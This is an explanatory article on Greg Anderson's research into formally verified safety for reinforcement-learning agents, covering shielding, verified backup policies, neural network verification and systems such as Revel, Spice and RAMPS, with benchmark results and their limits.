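# Greg Anderson's research on formally verified safety for learning systems

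## What problem does Anderson work on, and what did he build on?

Greg Anderson is an assistant professor of computer science at Reed College in Portland, Oregon. His research combines machine learning with formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets a stated property in every case the model allows. Reed's *Faculty Profiles* list his special interest as neurosymbolic learning, which combines deep neural networks with traditional, structured programs. He earned his undergraduate degree at the University of Virginia and his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, where Işıl Dillig and Swarat Chaudhuri co-supervised him.

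His doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic Approaches to Safe Machine Learning* (Anderson, 2023), starts from the observation that neural networks solve problems older methods could not, but are very hard to analyse, and a tiny change to an input can completely change the output. The thesis takes up two problems that follow from this. The first is proving that a network is robust, meaning that its answer stays the same under small changes to the input. The second is keeping an agent safe while it is still learning by trial and error, which has been the focus of most of his work since.

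### Trial and error, with a limit on the errors

Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by letting it try actions and rewarding the good ones until it earns a high total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and in current systems this is often a neural network. The agent makes mistakes early in training, which is dangerous if it is learning to steer a real car.

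Anderson states the task as a constrained Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution of starting states, a reward r(s, a), and a cost c(s, a). The cost is 1 if the action leads into a state that the specification marks as unsafe, and 0 otherwise. As a rule the agent knows which states are unsafe but does not know P or r. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1, and R(π) is the return that policy π earns on average. Anderson also assumes that a run ends the moment the agent enters an unsafe state. Each run therefore costs exactly 0 or 1, and the average cost C(π) is simply the probability that a run contains a safety violation. Safe reinforcement learning is then the problem:

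maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ δ

where δ is the probability of a violation that the designer will tolerate.

As written, the constraint applies only to the final policy, so a learner could satisfy it and still crash many cars during training. *Safe and Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides on Anderson's website, includes a common method of this kind, in which the learner subtracts a penalty for unsafe behavior from its reward and alternates between adjusting the size of the penalty and adjusting the policy. This method provides safety only once training has converged.

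Safe exploration is a stricter requirement. Training produces a sequence of policies π₀, …, πₙ, and the learner runs each of them in the environment to collect data, so the constraint C(πᵢ) ≤ δ must hold for every one. Verifying this is harder than verifying a finished image classifier because there are many networks instead of one, and each has to be judged by the long-run consequences of its actions.

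With δ = 0.01, a training process of ten thousand runs can contain about a hundred violations even though every policy in it meets the constraint. With δ = 0, which Anderson calls verified reinforcement learning, no violations are allowed. It then matters only whether a bad event can happen, not how likely it is, so a safety proof can leave out probabilities and be based on which states the system can reach. Computer scientists have long studied the same question for ordinary programs.

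### Shielding

A network that changes thousands of times during training is hard to prove safe. Shielding checks the network's actions instead. A shield combines a monitor, which decides whether the agent may carry out a proposed action, with a way of supplying a safe action when the monitor rejects the proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) developed this approach for learning agents. Three of the paper's six authors were in Austin.

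Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre a second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres a second flow in whenever a valve is open. The agent must learn to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level. It must also never let the tank overflow or run dry, and it must wait three seconds after switching the valve before switching it again, to limit wear.

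The engineer writes the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step". The engineer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, here a coarse finite description of how the water level can move. The abstraction doesn't need to include probabilities or anything about energy. It must include every behaviour of the real tank, and may include others.

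An algorithm combines the two into a safety game. At each turn the environment makes any move that the abstraction permits, and the agent's side responds with an action. The agent's side wins if play never enters an unsafe state. The winning region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does. A solver finds this region by starting with all the safe states and repeatedly removing those where some environment move leaves no action that stays in the set, until no more can be removed. The game for the tank has 602 states. The shield permits an action exactly when the next state lies in the winning region.

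The game has to account for later steps, as the tank example shows. An agent that opens the valve must leave it open for three seconds, during which 6 litres may come in and none go out. A level of 94 litres is safe in itself, but opening the valve then could make the tank unsafe, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres.

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy that doesn't account for it, but it has to stay on after training because the agent may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield replaced.

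Alshiekh and colleagues prove that both kinds of shield are correct and interfere minimally. Correctness means that the agent never violates the specification and always has at least one permitted action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. Both guarantees depend on the abstraction being right. The game counts any play in which the environment breaks the abstraction as a win for the agent's side, so a shield guarantees nothing once the environment does something the abstraction doesn't allow.

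They also depend on δ = 0. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, proved that once the designer tolerates some risk, no shield can in general be both safe and minimally interfering. In their counterexample, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a harmless door and a deadly one, and the limit on risk is one half. A policy that takes the deadly door in only one room stays within the limit. But a shield observes only the room the agent is in, so it must either block the deadly door there, which interferes with a policy that was within the limit, or permit the deadly doors in both rooms, which allows a policy that always takes one.

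In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, with a neural network choosing its heading. The shield's only input was which side of the car, if any, was within 60 pixels of a wall, and computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when the simulation ended. In this toy example, a very crude model was enough to keep the car safe while the network learned to drive.

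Someone still has to supply the crude model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call the main downside of their approach. Later shields are somewhat more flexible. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, 2025) prove a shield safe in advance for a whole family of environments and let it permit more actions as measurements narrow the family. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, 2025) combine ready-made shields as a robot discovers new obstacles. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025) rewrite the logical assumptions when the environment violates them. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) re-estimate the transition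 probabilities during training, though some safety violations occur in the process.

Anderson's own version replaces the winning strategy of a finite game with a backup policy, a safe controller that takes over when the monitor rejects an action. (His thesis often calls this controller the shield.) The monitor approves an action if the backup policy could take over right afterwards and keep the system safe from then on. In a game, an action is acceptable if any strategy could keep the system safe afterwards, but here the backup policy itself must be able to do so. A poor backup policy therefore makes the monitor strict and leaves the agent little freedom. This dependence on the backup policy drives much of his work. Improving the policy during training would help, provided that it stays simple enough to verify.

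### Policies written as programs

A programmatic policy is a policy written as a short structured program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) learned such policies for TORCS, a car-racing simulator. A person first supplies a sketch, a grammar that fixes the general shape of the program. For the car, the sketch allowed if-then-else branches over PID controllers, standard devices that compute an action from the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. One program that the method found for the accelerator consists of three coefficients and a single rule that uses two of the car's 29 sensors. If the car is within 0.001 of the track's centre line, the program drives the engine-speed reading towards 0.44; otherwise it aims for 0.40.

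Such a program is hard to find because a small edit can change the reward abruptly and there is no gradient to follow. So the method first trains a neural policy and then searches for the program that imitates it most closely. During the search, an imperfect program will steer the car into positions the network never reached, such as heading for a wall. The method collects these positions and records what the network would do in them. When the researchers left this step out, twelve hours of searching failed to produce a program that could finish a race.

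The programs were slower than the network, taking about 62 seconds a lap on the easier training track compared with 54. But they finished all four unfamiliar tracks they were tested on, and the network crashed on every one. Standard symbolic tools could also prove properties of the programs, such as that the acceleration command cannot jump by 0.49 or more when the engine-speed readings barely change. Proving that the car stays on the road would also require a model of the car and the road.

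Imitation also ties the program to one fixed teacher. In *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) replaced the single act of copying with a cycle called Propel, which Anderson describes in three steps. *Lift* takes the current program π into a larger class of policies, where a neural network f can add a correction, so the action in state s becomes π(s) + f(s). *Update* holds the program fixed and improves the network by gradient steps. *Project* searches for a new program that imitates the improved combined policy, and the cycle repeats from that program.

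This is a form of mirror descent, a method for optimising under a constraint (here, that the policy be a program) by stepping outside the permitted set and then projecting back onto it. Verma and colleagues proved that, on average over T rounds, the programs fall short of the best one by at most of order σ√(1/T + ε) + β, where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, β their bias, and ε the error of the projection. Errors from imperfect imitation therefore do not accumulate from round to round. The proof assumes that cost is a convex function on the space of policies, which is a strong assumption for tasks like driving a racing car.

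On Alpine-2, the track where the neural learner did worst, it crashed in 92% of 25 trials, while Propel's programs crashed in 16%. But the simple hand-written controller that Propel started from never crashed on any track. Propel cut the median lap time on Alpine-2 from that controller's 403 seconds to 257, so learning made the car faster but less safe. Nothing in the objective ruled this out, and the researchers counted crashes during training but did not limit them.

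### The two lines meet in Austin

Verma and Chaudhuri were at Rice University when they published both papers on programmatic policies. By the time of Anderson's doctorate, Chaudhuri was in Austin, where his group worked on neurosymbolic learning and Dillig's worked on program analysis, which means proving facts about every possible run of a program. The two supervisors had already worked together on a 2015 program synthesis paper with John Feser, and the policy language that Verma and colleagues used in 2018 follows a design from that paper.

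Shielding needed a backup policy that could improve while remaining verifiable, and Propel could improve programs but did not address safety. Anderson combined the two by making the backup policy a program and letting a neural network act whenever the monitor approves. Together, the program and the network form one neurosymbolic policy. Gradient steps improve the network, and the projection turns what it has learned into a better backup policy. The projection now requires program analysis, because each new program must be proved safe as well as imitate the network closely. Anderson, Verma, Dillig and Chaudhuri published this system, called Revel, in 2020.

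## How can an agent be proved safe while it learns, if its environment is known?

The most direct way to keep a learning agent safe would be to verify its neural network again after every update. Revel uses a different method because verifying even a single network is difficult, a problem Anderson's thesis addresses first.

### Verifying the network itself

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) presented Charon, a tool that proves or refutes a network's robustness. The user specifies a region of inputs, such as every version of an image in which the bright pixels are made brighter, and the class that the network should assign to all of them. For an input x, F(x) is the score of that class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust on the region if F(x) is positive for every x in it.

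Charon first runs gradient descent on F to look for a counterexample, an input where F(x) is zero or less. If the search fails, Charon attempts a proof by abstract interpretation, which means computing with sets that contain every state the system can reach, and possibly some it cannot. It passes the whole input region through the network layer by layer and checks whether the correct class has the highest score at every point in the resulting set.

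The extra states can make a proof fail. In a toy network from the paper, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the two classes score a + 1 and a + 2, where a = max(0, 2x + 1). The second class always wins by exactly 1. But separate intervals for the two scores run from 1 to 4 and from 2 to 5, and because they overlap, they don't prove that the second class wins. One remedy is to use a more precise kind of set, such as a zonotope (a symmetric polytope), which can represent how the two scores vary together. Another is to split the region, because the two intervals don't overlap on any stretch of x shorter than 0.5.

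When Charon finds neither a counterexample nor a proof, it cuts the region in two and starts again on each part. The kind of set and the position of the cut greatly affect the running time. Good choices are hard to work out by hand, so the researchers tuned the strategy automatically on 12 problems from an aircraft collision-avoidance network, then applied it to image classifiers. If Charon reports a proof, the network is robust on the region. A reported counterexample may not quite violate robustness, because Charon must accept any point where F(x) is below a tiny threshold to guarantee that it finishes.

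The test set had 602 problems on seven small image networks. The rival tools, ReluVal and Reluplex, could not handle the one convolutional network. On the others, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Part of this lead came from Charon's search for counterexamples, which refuted 123 properties, while Reluplex refuted one and ReluVal none. Charon was also better at finding proofs, and ReluVal proved only 35 to 70% of the properties that Charon proved.

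Newer tools can handle much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports on a contest whose largest network had 138 million parameters. The winner, α,β-CROWN, also computes bounds and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its architecture as well as its size. One benchmark consists of two vision transformers that its designers cut down to about 70,000 parameters each because such networks are hard to verify. Kaulen and colleagues still call network verification an open problem.

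These contest problems mostly concern a single pass through a network. An agent's network acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. A verifier must therefore pass its sets through the network and the environment in turn, and the sets tend to grow at every step. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 such problems, whose controllers have at most a thousand neurons each. It took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove that a cruise controller keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. For a quadrotor, one tool took 33 seconds, another took 58 minutes, and a third failed. No tool could verify the spacecraft-docking controller on the full set of starting states.

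The way a network is trained also affects how hard it is to verify. One of the tools, CORA, took 412 seconds to verify a robot-navigation controller trained in the standard way, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

### Training a network together with its proof

*Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) presents CAROL, a system that makes provability part of the training objective. CAROL produces a policy and a certificate, a machine-checkable proof that small errors in the agent's observations cannot reduce its reward by much. The policy is robust if no adversary that can shift every observation by up to ε can lower its average reward by Δ or more.

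CAROL learns a model of the environment and uses it to simulate the current policy on boxes of states. In the paper's small example, the agent starts in state 1 and its action equals the state it observes. The reward is the sum of state and action, and the next state is that sum plus noise that averages zero. Without interference, the total reward over two steps averages 6. If an adversary can shift each observation by up to 0.5, the first action lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the second (ignoring noise) between 1 and 3, and the average total reward between 4 and 8. The certificate therefore guarantees an average total of at least 4. This lower bound is differentiable, so the learner can raise it by gradient steps while improving the ordinary reward.

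CAROL learns its environment model from data, so its certificate holds only with high probability and weakens as the horizon, the number of future steps it covers, grows. CAROL lowers the guaranteed reward by (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T)·C, where δ_E is the chance that the model's error exceeds its stated limit, T is the horizon and C is a constant. The experiments used δ_E = 0.1, which makes the deduction about 65% of C for a horizon of ten steps.

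Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots. Even with observation errors of only 1/255, it could not certify good performance for the four-legged Ant at ten steps or for HalfCheetah at twenty. The policies were far more robust against actual attacks than the verifier could prove. With errors more than ten times as large, Ant's average reward fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, while that of the algorithm CAROL builds on fell from 4,052 to 406. The certificate concerns the finished policy's reward and does not keep the agent out of unsafe states during training.

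### Verifying the backup policy instead

*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) reports that the best verifiers of the time could not verify any of its benchmark networks within half an hour. Verifiers in 2026 finish some similar tasks in seconds, though on different networks. But a three-second check after each of 100,000 updates would still take three and a half days. A failed check would also leave the learner with no safe policy to run.

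Revel verifies only the backup policy. Its monitor relies on a worst-case environment model, written P#. For a state s and an action a, P#(s, a) is a set containing every state that could come next. Like the abstraction behind a safety game, the model can also include states that could not actually come next, and it contains no probabilities.

The safety proof for a backup policy g takes the form of an inductive invariant. This is a set of states φ that meets three conditions:

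1. φ contains every starting state.
2. If the system is in φ and g chooses the action, every next state that P# allows is also in φ.
3. φ contains no unsafe state.

A system that starts in φ and follows g therefore never leaves φ and never becomes unsafe. Revel again uses abstract interpretation to find such a set. It begins with a box around the starting states and repeatedly applies the backup policy and the worst-case model, which gives boxes that cover every state the system can reach.

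The monitor uses the same set. When the network f proposes an action f(s), Revel applies this rule:

if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, carry out f(s); otherwise carry out g(s)

The agent takes the network's action if every possible next state lies in the invariant φ. Otherwise the backup policy acts, and by the second condition it also keeps the system in φ. The argument holds for any network, even an untrained one that proposes actions at random.

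Suppose an agent heats and cools a room. An action a changes the temperature by a degrees, plus or minus 0.5, and any temperature above 30 degrees is unsafe. The room starts between 20 and 25 degrees, and the backup policy always chooses −1. The set of temperatures up to 30 degrees is an inductive invariant because it contains every starting temperature and no unsafe ones, and the backup action takes any temperature in the set to at most 29.5.

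At 28 degrees the network proposes +2. The next temperature could be anywhere from 29.5 to 30.5, so the monitor rejects the action and the backup policy cools the room to between 26.5 and 27.5. If the network proposes +1 instead, the result lies between 28.5 and 29.5, and the action goes ahead. In general, the monitor allows any action up to 29.5 minus the current temperature, so it doesn't restrict the network when the room is cool but permits very little heating near the limit.

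The proof depends on the model of the environment being accurate. If a faulty heater could throw the temperature off by a whole degree, the monitor would still allow +1.5 at 28 degrees, and the room could reach 30.5. Anderson and colleagues warn that users who misspecify the environment or the safety property may believe an unsafe system is safe.

For each task in Revel's experiments, the proof guarantees only that no violation can occur within a fixed number of steps T from any state in φ, which is weaker than permanent safety. Training runs lasted at most 100 or 200 steps, so a T of that length covers a whole run. A controller that operates for longer would need a proof for a larger T, or an invariant that fully meets the second condition.

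### Improving the backup policy without losing the proof

Revel improves its backup policy with the lift, update and project cycle from Propel, so that a weak backup policy doesn't limit the network throughout training. The cycle starts from a safe backup policy and an invariant for it, and someone has to construct this first policy by hand.

*Lift* trains a neural network to imitate the current backup policy g and combines the two under the monitor's rule. If the network imitates g badly, only performance is affected, because safety depends on g and φ alone.

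*Update* changes the network but not g or φ, so every intermediate policy is safe and the learner can collect data with any of them. Revel can make thousands of these updates without a new proof.

*Project* produces a new backup policy and an invariant for it. Only this step needs new verification, and it verifies a simple program. The new invariant contains every starting state, so the next run begins inside it.

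The programs are piecewise linear. They divide the state space into regions with flat boundaries, and in each region the action is a linear function of the state. To refine a program, Revel picks a region, splits it in two and fits a new linear controller to each part. It keeps the change if the program now imitates the combined policy more closely.

Each fitted controller must also be safe, but computing the set of all safe controllers is intractable, so Revel checks only controllers near the current one. A linear controller is a list of numbers, and Revel draws a box around the current list, large enough to contain the next gradient step. It searches the box for unsafe controllers, trims the box to exclude them, and repeats this until abstract interpretation proves that every controller left in the box is safe. It then takes a gradient step towards better imitation, moves the result back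 into the box if it has landed outside, and draws a new box around it. As Anderson explains, Revel therefore verifies only a thin tube around the path that the controller takes during fitting.

Frequent intervention by the backup policy slows learning. When it acts, the action does not depend on the network, so the network gets no useful gradient from that step. This effect appears in the regret bound, which limits how far the backup policies fall short, on average over T rounds, of the best possible one. The shortfall is at most of order

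σ√(1/T + ε) + β + Lζ

The first two terms are Propel's bound, with σ, β and ε again standing for noise, bias and projection error. The monitor adds the third term, Lζ, where L measures how sharply the gradient of the cost can change and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the backup policy intervenes. More rounds of training alone do not shrink this term, but a backup policy that can recover from more situations should intervene less often. The bound assumes a convex cost, as Propel's does, but the safety proof does not.

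### Ten control tasks

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated tasks with continuous states and actions, and compared it with three alternatives. The first was DDPG, a standard learning algorithm, with an added penalty for safety violations. The second, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), aims to limit violations during training but doesn't guarantee zero. The third was Revel with its initial backup policy fixed, which represents earlier shields such as those of Alshiekh and colleagues.

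The table lists the average number of violations per complete training run and the share of Revel's training time spent computing new backup policies and their proofs.

| Task | What counts as a violation | DDPG | CPO | Revel's time on backup policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mountain-car | driving over the hill on the wrong side | 0 | 3.6 | 73.7% |
| road | speeding | 0 | 0 | 90.8% |
| road-2d | speeding | 113.4 | 70.8 | 95.1% |
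| noisy-road | speeding | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 93.0% |
| noisy-road-2d | speeding | 107.4 | 0 | 96.5% |
| obstacle | entering a forbidden area beside the route | 12.4 | 1.0 | 86.5% |
| obstacle2 | entering a forbidden area on the route | 96.0 | 118.6 | 83.2% |
| pendulum | swinging too fast | 92.4 | 9,906.0 | 8.0% |
| acc (cruise control) | hitting the car ahead | 4.0 | 673.0 | 4.9% |
| car-racing | entering the area the car must circle | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 78.5% |

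The two unverified methods, DDPG and CPO, each had violations on eight of the ten tasks. CPO had more than DDPG on five tasks, even though the researchers had lowered CPO's tolerance for violations from 25 to 1. Revel has no column because its count of zero follows from the proof.

This safety did not reduce performance much. Revel matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks and was slightly worse on two. It outperformed CPO on four and was slightly worse on two. In the cruise-control task, the agent should follow the lead car as closely as possible. Sample runs of DDPG and CPO ended in a crash. The version of Revel with a fixed backup policy braked earliest and stayed furthest back, while full Revel closed the gap faster, braked later and still avoided a collision.

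Revel outperformed a version with a fixed backup policy on four of the ten tasks, by a wide margin on mountain-car and noisy-road. On the other six, the extra computation needed to update the policy brought no clear gain.

That computation took about 87% of training time on average across eight of the tasks, excluding pendulum and cruise control, whose safety properties are simple. On noisy-road-2d, updating the network took 16 minutes, while computing five new backup policies took seven hours. Computing backup policies took roughly twice as long in two dimensions as in one on both the plain and the noisy road, and these are very small problems compared with controlling a real robot.

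The researchers also had to build all ten worst-case models by hand. They started from the physics of each task and replaced curved functions, such as sines, with straight-line upper and lower bounds, because the verifier could not handle the curved functions directly. Each model then stayed fixed throughout training, even though the agent was collecting data about the real dynamics. Anderson notes that Revel cannot be used where nobody can write down such a model in advance.

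## What remains of the guarantee when the environment must be learned?

When Anderson and colleagues published Revel, they suggested improving the model during training as future work. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2022) presents Anderson's next system, Spice, which starts with no model. The agent learns one from its own experience and checks its actions against it. Because a learned model can be wrong, Spice makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out.

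### Working backwards from the safety requirement

Training alternates between the real environment and a simulated one. In the experiments, the agent completed ten real runs, updated its model with the new data, and practised on 70 simulated runs before returning to the real environment. The first real runs take place before any model exists, so no shield protects them.

The learned model predicts one step ahead: given a state s and an action a, it estimates the next state s′. To check a proposed action, Spice simplifies the model near the current state to a linear formula with an error term:

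s′ = As + Ba + c + Δ

Spice recomputes the matrices A and B and the vector c for each check. Every entry of the unknown error Δ lies between −ε and ε.

Spice then finds the safe actions by computing a weakest precondition, which is the least restrictive condition that, if true now, ensures a required condition later. Edsger Dijkstra developed the idea for ordinary programs. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be positive, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In Spice, the environment model takes the place of the program, and the requirement is that every state up to the horizon be safe. Working backward from the last state, Spice replaces each state with the linear formula for it, assuming the worst possible error each time, until only the current state and the planned actions are left.

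Anderson's thesis illustrates this with a car that must not exceed a speed of 1. An acceleration a changes the speed v to v + 0.1a, plus or minus 0.01. The car is travelling at 0.9, and the horizon is two steps. After the first step the speed could be as high as 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.01, and after the second as high as 0.9 + 0.1a₀ + 0.1a₁ + 0.02. Neither may exceed 1, which gives two conditions:

a₀ ≤ 0.9 and a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8

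Suppose the network proposes a₀ = 1, which breaks the first condition. Spice looks for a pair of accelerations that meets both conditions, with the first as close as possible to 1. This is a quadratic program: it minimises a squared distance subject to linear conditions. Standard solvers are fast enough to run at every step. Anderson's answer is 0.8, which is correct only if the second acceleration cannot be negative. If the car can brake, it can accelerate by 0.9 and then by −0.1, so the answer is 0.9. Spice carries out only the first action and repeats the calculation at the next step.

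Many safe regions have a more complicated shape. A robot might be safe if it is to the right of one line or below another, and it could move between the two areas during the planned steps. Checking every sequence of areas over five steps would mean 2⁵ = 32 cases. Spice checks only the two in which the robot stays in the same area throughout. This excludes some safe plans, but the robot can still change areas by passing through their overlap.

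The safety theorem has three assumptions. The chance that the model's error exceeds ε is less than δ for any state and action, the linear formula covers the model's predictions everywhere the agent could get to within the horizon, and a plan that passes the check exists at every step. The state after i steps is then safe with probability at least

(1 − δ)^i

for any i below the horizon. With δ = 0.01, the state after four steps is safe with a probability of at least 96%. (The paper also gives a formula for the model accuracy that a chosen safety level requires, but it is mistaken. For 95% safety and a horizon of five, it would let the model exceed its error limit 98% of the time, while the theorem itself requires about 1.3%.)

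### Fewer violations, but not everywhere

Anderson and colleagues tested Spice on the same ten tasks as Revel, with a horizon of five steps. They compared it with CPO, the constrained learning method from the Revel experiments, and with CSC-MBPO, their own version of conservative safety critics. In CSC-MBPO, a neural network estimates the long-term danger of each action, and the agent keeps drawing new actions until one has a low enough estimate. On average, Spice had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO.

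Most of Spice's lead over CSC-MBPO comes from mountain-car, where it had 6 violations against 2,389, and obstacle, where it had 2 against 124. The averages are geometric means of the ratios for each task, and over the other six tasks with violations the reduction is only about 8%. Spice did worse than CSC-MBPO on three of those six: cruise control (286 against 137), car-racing (1,169 against 1,047) and obstacle2 (1,861 against 1,773). Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear formula may be too crude for these tasks, and that a neural critic can learn to recognise dangers more than five steps away. Revel, which uses hand-built models, had no violations on any of the ten tasks.

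Planning further ahead can reduce safety violations or increase them. With a horizon of one step, the agent can easily reach a state where every action is unsafe, and on the obstacle benchmark violations fell as the horizon grew. But on cruise control, mountain-car and noisy-road-2d, very long horizons led to more violations, because the margin for error grows with every step. In the speed-limit example it grows by 0.01 a step, so after ten steps it takes up the whole gap between 0.9 and 1. If the car had no brakes, no eleven-step plan would pass the check, even though the car is still well below the limit. When no plan passes, Spice uses a simple backup controller that cannot always keep the system safe.

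Yuning Wang and He Zhu criticised this short horizon in 2024. They argued that Spice cannot extend its check to a whole task and therefore still has many violations, even though it is based on formal logic. They also objected to the computation needed to solve an optimisation problem at every step. Their system, VELM, learns the environment as an explicit formula built from operations such as sines and powers. It imitates the neural policy with a simpler controller, verifies that controller over the entire task, and confines the network to the region the proof covers. The proof still applies to the learned formula, which matches the real environment only with high probability.

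Anderson's thesis also presents MSSC, a shield made entirely of neural networks, which is trained to avoid danger in a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no harm. MSSC had fewer safety violations than Spice on three of four tasks and could handle a more complex robot task on which Spice found no safe action from any starting state. But MSSC uses a network to estimate the risk, so an action the shield allows may be unsafe even in the learned model.

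### One linear model for the whole environment

Spice failed on the robot task because its symbolic model could not represent the robot's movements accurately. RAMPS, which Anderson developed with Verma and two other researchers at Pennsylvania State University, keeps the formal check but uses a single linear model for every state (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026, *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*).

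Few real systems are linear, so RAMPS can use an idea from Koopman operator theory and add variables to the state that make the system behave almost linearly. Suppose that at each step a variable x becomes 0.9x and another variable y becomes 0.5y + x². The square makes the rule for y nonlinear. But x² becomes 0.81x² at each step, so a model that tracks x, y and x² is exactly linear. Most systems would need infinitely many extra variables for an exact match. RAMPS trains a neural network to find a limited number that work well, and estimates the remaining error from data not used in training.

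The check uses a control barrier function, which is a function h that is zero or positive in the safe states and negative in the unsafe ones. For the car, h could be 1 − v, the distance from the speed limit. A basic version of the rule requires h at the next step to be at least λ times its current value, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.8, a car at 0.9 may reach 0.92 in one step but no more, so it can approach the limit only gradually. RAMPS applies the rule several steps ahead and adds a margin for model error:

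h(zⱼ) ≥ λ^j · h(z₀) + Eⱼ

Here z₀ is the current state, zⱼ is the state the model predicts after j steps, and Eⱼ is the most that errors accumulated over j steps could reduce h.

A pendulum shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. A motor's torque changes the pendulum's speed during the current step but doesn't affect its angle until the next. Suppose each step lasts 0.05 seconds, the angle must stay below 0.4 radians, and gravity is negligible. A pendulum at 0.39 radians that is turning at 0.1 radians per second will be at 0.395 after one step, whatever the motor does. A one-step check therefore allows any torque, including one that raises the speed to 0.4. The pendulum will then reach 0.415 one step later, and no torque can prevent it. A two-step check would reject that torque because it keeps the speed from rising above 0.1.

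Kushwaha and Biron (2026) found a related limit in separate work, *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*. Their filter also combines a learned Koopman model with barrier functions, but it reduced violations on complex walking robots only in some settings. They propose multi-step versions as a remedy.

Since long horizons have their own drawbacks, RAMPS adjusts the horizon at every step. It searches for the longest one, up to five steps, for which some plan meets all the conditions. It then chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the network's proposal and carries out that action. If no horizon works, a backup policy takes over. The calculation takes less than half a millisecond on average, which largely answers the objection about computing time.

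### From pendulum to humanoid

Ambadkar and colleagues tested RAMPS on a pendulum and four simulated walking robots. The largest task, SafeHumanoid, has 348 state variables, while earlier formal methods struggled with more than about ten. The table shows the average number of violations during training. The first results column is for the best of three methods that learn to limit violations without a shield. PPO and SAC are standard learning algorithms.

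| Task | Best method without a shield | Spice with a Koopman model | RAMPS, plain linear model, PPO | RAMPS, Koopman model, PPO | RAMPS, Koopman model, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 25 |
| SafeHopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 | 49 |
| SafeCheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 | 21 |
| SafeAnt | 1,221 | failed | 162 | 111 | 242 |
| SafeHumanoid | 172 | failed | 137 | 154 | 11 |

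Every version of RAMPS had fewer violations than the methods it was compared with on every task. VELM and three other methods did not train stably on the walking robots, and passed 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to 30,000 steps. But on SafeHumanoid, the choice of learning algorithm mattered more than the shield. With PPO, the Koopman version had only about 10% fewer violations than the best method without a shield, a difference well within the variation between runs. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that PPO can become unstable when something else changes its proposed actions.

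When the researchers removed the margin for model error, violations continued throughout training, whatever the other settings. The plain linear model is less accurate than the Koopman model, so it needs a wider margin. This gave it the fewest violations on SafeCheetah but a lower reward.

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that the system stays safe as long as some plan passes the check at every step and the model's error never exceeds ε. The backup policy acts when no plan passes, which happened in less than 2% of steps on the walking robots and never on Pendulum or SafeHumanoid. The remaining violations on Pendulum and SafeHumanoid must therefore have come from errors larger than ε, or from the first data collection, before the shield existed.

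### Testing the probability bound

To set ε, RAMPS measures the model's error on N held-out samples, sorts the results and takes the value at a chosen quantile q. The researchers found that the 99th percentile, q = 0.99, worked well. They prove that a new error exceeds ε with a probability of at most

δ = 1 − q + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + 1/(4 · 2^(1/3) · N^(2/3))

If some plan passes the check at every step, the system stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − Kδ.

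For example, if q = 0.99 and N = 10,000, δ is about 0.047. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then 76% for five steps, 53% for ten and less than 1% for 21. From 22 steps on, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A guarantee of 95% over 1,000 steps would take at least four trillion samples.

The formula for δ is looser than it needs to be. If all the errors are independent draws from the same distribution, a new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so with the same numbers it exceeds ε with probability 101/10,001, or about 0.0101. Even with this smaller δ, the bound would guarantee nothing after 99 steps. Independence is also a doubtful assumption for a learning agent, because its policy keeps changing and leads it into states that are rare in its earlier data.

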